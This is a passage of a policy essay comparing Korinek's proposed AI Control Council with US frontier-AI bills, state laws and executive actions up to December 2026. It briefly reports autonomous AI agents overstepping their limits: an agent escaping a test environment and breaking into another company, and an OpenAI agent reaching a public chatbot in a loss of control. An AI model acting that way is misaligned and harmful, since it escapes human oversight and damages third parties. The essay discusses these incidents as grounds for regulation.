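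The nuclear precedent is less encouraging. Congress established the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in 1946. A 1954 law required it to continue the weapons programme, promote private nuclear power, and protect the public from the hazards of that power. A history on the NRC's website calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". According to the NRC's *Our History*, the commission tried to keep the public safe without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the industry's growth. During the 1960s, more and more critics charged that its rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC, even supporters of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the law splitting the commission that October, and the NRC and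 a separate energy research agency opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

Korinek wants his Council to do its work while ensuring that it "does not handicap advances in AI". This is uncomfortably close to the Atomic Energy Commission's aim, although that commission had orders to promote an industry, while the Council would only have to avoid holding one back. Any sensible regulator considers the drawbacks of its rules, but Korinek's phrase, read literally, doesn't require the Council to weigh them against the benefits. Almost any serious restriction slows somebody's work, so a company could cite the clause against nearly every order. It would be better to tell the Council to compare the progress lost with the harm prevented.

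The 1974 law also separated research from regulation, whereas Korinek would combine them in one agency. The conflict of interest is milder here because the research is about control. Still, an agency that has spent years developing a control method may be slow to admit that the method doesn't work.

### A new agency or the old ones

Lina Khan summed up the case for existing agencies when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." Tom Wheeler quotes her in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* and agrees, but argues that Congress wrote those laws for an industrial economy. The FTC's principal statute dates from 1914. The age of a law proves little, since an old law can be broad. Wheeler's better argument is that agencies acting separately in their own sectors don't produce a national policy.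 He wants a specialist agency that identifies risks, develops codes of conduct with industry experts, and penalizes companies that break them.

Korinek also points to Ryan Calo's proposal for a federal agency to oversee robotics, which he considers complementary to his own. Creating both agencies would add another jurisdictional boundary to dispute, because a robot running on an advanced AI model would fall under both.

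Engler would instead give existing agencies new powers to demand the code, data and models behind an algorithm, and to write rules for a whole category of algorithms in a field they already regulate. To qualify, the category would have to pose a risk to something like health care, jobs or credit, and affect either a large number of people or more than a quarter of a particular group, such as the workers in one occupation.

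Korinek's main objection to a central regulator is that the human and algorithmic parts of a decision can't be separated. If a loan officer relies on a credit score, one agency would regulate the officer and another the software. The central regulator would also know less about lending than the agency regulating the officer.

That seems right for loans and hiring. It works less well for an AI agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company, because the agent's behaviour has little to do with any one sector. Engler says a new agency is worth considering for online platforms, which are Korinek's main example. He also concedes that his approach would be slow and lag behind new kinds of algorithm, so regulators could still act too late, which is Korinek's complaint. The case for a Council is therefore strongest for platforms and general-purpose systems. For hiring and credit,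 Congress would do better to strengthen existing agencies.

### Talent, capture and audits

All of these plans require people who understand AI, and the government has few of them. Guha and colleagues report that less than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. Korinek argues that many leading experts take the control problem seriously and would join a Council that promised to make progress on it. Wheeler would also pay them properly. The shortage is partly an argument for the Council, because staffing one expert body is easier than staffing the fifteen or so agencies that Engler lists as possible recipients of the new powers.

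The experts may also be too close to the industry. Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, and most people who know advanced AI well work for those companies or might want to later. Companies can also influence the rules from outside the agency. Guha and colleagues describe how Pymetrics, which sold AI hiring tools, developed an audit tool and then worked with a political strategy firm to lobby for New York City's law requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools. Wheeler's jointly written codes would make it even easier for companies to shape the rules. Korinek doesn't discuss capture, but his publication rule would let outsiders check the Council's work, and his research programme could train experts who don't depend on a company for access or money.

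Guha and colleagues also doubt that audits are feasible. A platform may run dozens of algorithms in parallel, and an auditor may struggle to isolate one of them. Nobody agrees on exactly what a bias audit should measure, and New York City twice delayed enforcing its audit law after receiving many comments and requests for clarification. Companies can also restrict what an auditor sees. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit but let people read it only if they signed a nondisclosure agreement.

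The Council's legal powers would help auditors gain access, but wouldn't settle what they should measure. Even imperfect audits can be useful. According to Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox*, audits have already revealed discrimination, inaccuracy and misuse of data. Auditors also don't always have to isolate an algorithm, since the chronological-feed experiments replaced the whole ranking. Financial auditing developed slowly too. It dates from the mid-nineteenth century, but US regulators standardized it only after the 1929 crash. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. Studies found that its inspections improved auditors' work, but the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

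Licensing is harder. A car's safety test can imitate a typical crash, but a general-purpose model has no typical use for a test to imitate. The developer also keeps updating the model, so the regulator has to decide which updates need a new licence. The FDA's median review time for a standard drug application was about ten months in 2018, which is a long time in AI. Large companies can more easily afford to apply than small ones, so licensing may protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Basing the licence on the developer's precautions, instead of on predictions about the model, would avoid the problem of having no typical use to test, but it wouldn't do much about the costs.

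### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Korinek wrote his article, Congress could still hope to protect the Council's members from dismissal. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had allowed it to stop presidents from firing FTC commissioners without a specific cause, and dozens of agencies had similar protections. President Trump then fired two FTC commissioners because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In the resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices overruled what was left of the 1935 precedent. They held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be free to remove the officials who exercise it.

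Executive power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing companies on behalf of the United States. A Council that forced companies to assess and fix their systems would almost certainly exercise executive power, so a president could fire members for ordering a remedy he disliked. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition" (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026), which a new AI agency would lack.

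A body that only funded research and published the findings might still keep some protection, because it wouldn't be enforcing anything against private companies. This is uncertain because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. Still, the possibility gives Congress another reason to separate the Council's research from its regulation, as Congress did with nuclear power.

The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to limit a president's influence. It could require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. These rules might stop a president from using the Council to punish a company he dislikes, but they do little about a president who wants the Council to do nothing. A quorum rule could even help him, because he could fire members until too few remained to act.

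This is a realistic worry. The Hoover Institution recounts that Trump withdrew a draft executive order on advanced AI, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. A weaker version in June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and ruled out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing. A Council whose members Trump could fire would have had little chance of imposing mandatory licensing. The Court's majority would call that accountability, since voters can punish a president for a weak regulator but not a commissioner whom nobody can remove. That argument is fair for ordinary regulation but weaker for rare disasters, because voters may see nothing wrong until one happens.

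## How US policy to December 2026 compares

Five years after Korinek's article, the United States has no AI Control Council, and no federal statute requires developers to submit their most advanced models for testing. Parts of his proposal exist in a small Commerce Department office, a White House task force and three states. Members of Congress have proposed much of the rest.

### Korinek's next step

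In 2023 Korinek and more than twenty co-authors, led by Markus Anderljung, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper about general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. It proposed several details that the Brookings article had left out. Developers would have to meet safety standards, including assessing a model's risks before release, letting outsiders examine it, and watching for new dangers afterwards. They would also register with the government and report to it. The government could enforce the standards by giving powers to a supervisory authority or by licensing frontier models. Korinek wrote about the subject again in a 2024 article for Lawfare.

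The 2021 article was largely about teenagers, echo chambers and misinformation, while the 2023 paper was mostly about models that could help someone build a weapon or could evade human control. The new focus fixed the weakest step in the earlier argument, which had used a news feed as a stand-in for an autonomous agent. But it also moved away from social control, where the Facebook evidence was more useful. The laws and bills of 2026 resemble the 2023 paper much more than the 2021 article.

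### Four bills and their regulators

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency.

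One criticism of the July text is that it barely creates the office it depends on. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the Under Secretary in a single line and doesn't require the Senate confirmation that other under secretaries of commerce need. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no section that sets up the office or authorizes money for it. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. By contrast, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the existing Commerce office that tests AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

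Congress could fix this by funding the office separately. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, praising its auditing rules and its narrower limits on state law. But 180 days is very little time to find an Under Secretary, hire experts and write the rules, especially if the office can't pay the experts well.

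Trahan's revised version, from November, no longer overrides stronger state laws. It also no longer has Obernolte formally on board, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They compare it with two newer bills that would also place a regulator in the Commerce Department:

- The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would give CAISI broad powers over developers and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed.
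- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

Only the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a bigger body than Korinek's Council. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their Department of Artificial Intelligence would review companies' plans before development and give final approval before public deployment. Advanced AI development would stop until the department had issued its safety rules. The bill would also ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The president would nominate the department's head, subject to a Senate vote, as the Constitution requires for cabinet secretaries.

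None of these designs makes the regulator very independent of the president. The three Commerce bills rely on a Secretary whom the president can dismiss, and so would a new cabinet department. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a multi-member commission might not have been much more independent.

The bills will also expire if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control, but President Trump could veto any that pass.

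The table sets Korinek's functions beside what existed and what Congress had in front of it in early December 2026.

| Function | In law | Voluntary or executive action | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on control | No statute of CAISI's own | CAISI, with $10 million a year | $100 million a year for CAISI (June draft) |
| Coverage | State laws on frontier developers | "Covered" models under an unpublished federal framework | FRONTIER: models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for big spenders |
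| Assessment and audit | State rules on safety frameworks; Illinois audits from 2028 | Federal review before release; auditors hired by 31 December | FRONTIER: annual private audits. SAFE: government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to restrict | No AI-specific federal power; export controls used instead | Staged release at the government's request | FRONTIER: emergency orders. SAFE: blocked releases. MONITOR and Sanders–Casar: prior approval |
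| Publication | State rules on publishing frameworks | CAISI has stopped publishing research | FRONTIER: redacted audits and risk reports |

### Research on control

CAISI is the closest match to the research half of the Council, but the resemblance is limited. Its job is to assess the safety of new AI systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the head of its parent institute was its acting head. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

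Two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a well-funded office that can't report bad news would fall short of what Korinek proposed.

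Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House Science Committee advanced an Obernolte bill to put the centre into law and authorize its funding. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the centre to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. This monitoring would help the government anticipate a control problem, but Korinek's Council was also supposed to find ways of solving it.

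### Assessment and audit

Federal assessment is still formally voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers may then submit a model up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but wanted to go further. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews.

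A second set of promises came in September, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding". The Super Intelligence Force, a task force he set up in the autumn, is supposed to follow up on the accord. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, giving itself 120 days, or until about 12 February, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", and one of its vice-chairs is building a system for companies to report incidents. But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026).

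The accord had no dates until December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the auditing commitment by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it a narrow task.

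California, New York and Illinois have gone further, with laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

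*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind the California law. Because companies know most about their models, the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows which rules work. It is gentler than Korinek's Council, which could impose remedies.

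The July FRONTIER Act would require developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a government-licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework is good enough. Without that second check, a company could pass every audit by following a weak framework.

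The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This improves on Korinek's instruction not to "handicap" progress, because it makes somebody weigh the two. But nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a disaster, and a verifier that is too strict may lose its customer. To counter that pressure, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and a verifier could lose its licence if it passed a model that turned out to be inadequately protected.

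The SAFE AI Act would rely less on this private market. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would embed government evaluators in the companies to test models before both internal and public use. Testing before internal use matters because several of the failures at OpenAI happened before the model's public release. But CAISI could hardly do this for every large developer on $10 million a year, so the bill would require a much bigger CAISI.

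### The power to stop a model

The federal government has already taken AI models off the market without any of these bills becoming law. On 12 June, ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July.

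The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The government completed its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. The think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this secrecy would make it easy to favour one company over another. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

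The term "de facto licensing" seems to describe the government's power accurately but to make the procedure sound fairer than it was. An applicant for an ordinary licence knows what standard to meet and where to appeal, whereas OpenAI had only a request from a government that had just shown what it could do to a competitor. The episode also suggests that a president who controls the regulator may use it aggressively against one company, for reasons outsiders cannot check, rather than leave it idle as feared.

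The July FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with a procedure. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could challenge it in court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. A government might still try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign users.

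The trigger for a halt is very demanding. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September would probably have counted as a loss of control, which developers would have to report, but it's hard to see how the Secretary could have ordered a halt on that fact alone. OpenAI paused voluntarily, and a company that preferred to continue might have been free to.

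MONITOR's approval requirement would shift the burden to the company, which would have to satisfy the regulator before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. SAFE's most unusual provision would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary's emergency halting power would start almost immediately.

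### Publishing what the government learns

Korinek wanted the Council to publish its lessons, but the federal government now publishes less. CAISI has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress started asking why. The states now do more by making companies publish their safety frameworks, but a framework mainly describes what a company plans to do, and readers also need to know what went wrong.

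Under the July FRONTIER Act, the public would see a redacted version of each annual audit and a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks. Companies could remove details for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety. This is safer than Korinek's blanket publication rule, but it also gives companies a way to hide embarrassing material, and the understaffed Under Secretary would be responsible for catching it.

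### The news feed drops out

The July FRONTIER Act would almost certainly not have covered the Facebook recommendation model that Korinek used to support his argument. A "frontier model" under the bill must first be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A recommender that predicts clicks and comments isn't general in that sense.

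The recommender would also fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is more than 300 times higher. At the generous training rate assumed earlier, the recommender would take more than 9,000 years to reach it. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

If a social network one day ranked its feed with a general-purpose model above the threshold, the bill would cover the model, but the duties would still concern catastrophic risk. They would not address the harms Korinek used to make his case, such as a slow increase in political anger or a small decline in the mood of millions of teenagers, because neither is a single incident that kills or injures 50 people.

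California's law uses almost the same definitions of a foundation model and a catastrophic risk. SAFE's sponsors say their bill sets requirements for frontier AI (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Rep. Jacobs's office, 2026), and Schiff says MONITOR would oversee the most advanced AI development. The Sanders–Casar bill targets superintelligence and its precursors, such as the ability to help design weapons. Meta has promised the White House an auditor, but none of the accord's published deadlines mentions Meta's feeds.

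Lawmakers kept Korinek's test of computing power, added one based on money, and dropped his test of reach, which a recommender with two billion users would easily pass. This is defensible, because a law with a clear threshold is easier to apply and the 2026 break-ins made autonomous models look much more urgent than news feeds. But Schiff still cites social media as a reason for AI legislation. "We failed on social media (and still are)," he wrote in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

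People who want to hold platforms responsible have mostly gone to court. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them and misled the public about the dangers. Families and school districts have filed many more suits against Meta and other platforms. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The same week, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said she became addicted to their products as a child.

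Lawsuits can do some of the Council's work. They force companies to hand over internal documents without the need for another whistleblower like Frances Haugen, and a large enough penalty makes a company pay for harm it used to ignore. But they are poorly suited to regulating a ranking formula. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs tend to challenge features such as endless scrolling instead of the choice to promote an angry post. Plaintiffs also have to show that they were harmed themselves, which excludes harm spread thinly across an electorate. Lawsuits are also slow. The Los Angeles plaintiff was an adult by the time she got her verdict, and Korinek wanted an agency because of this kind of delay.
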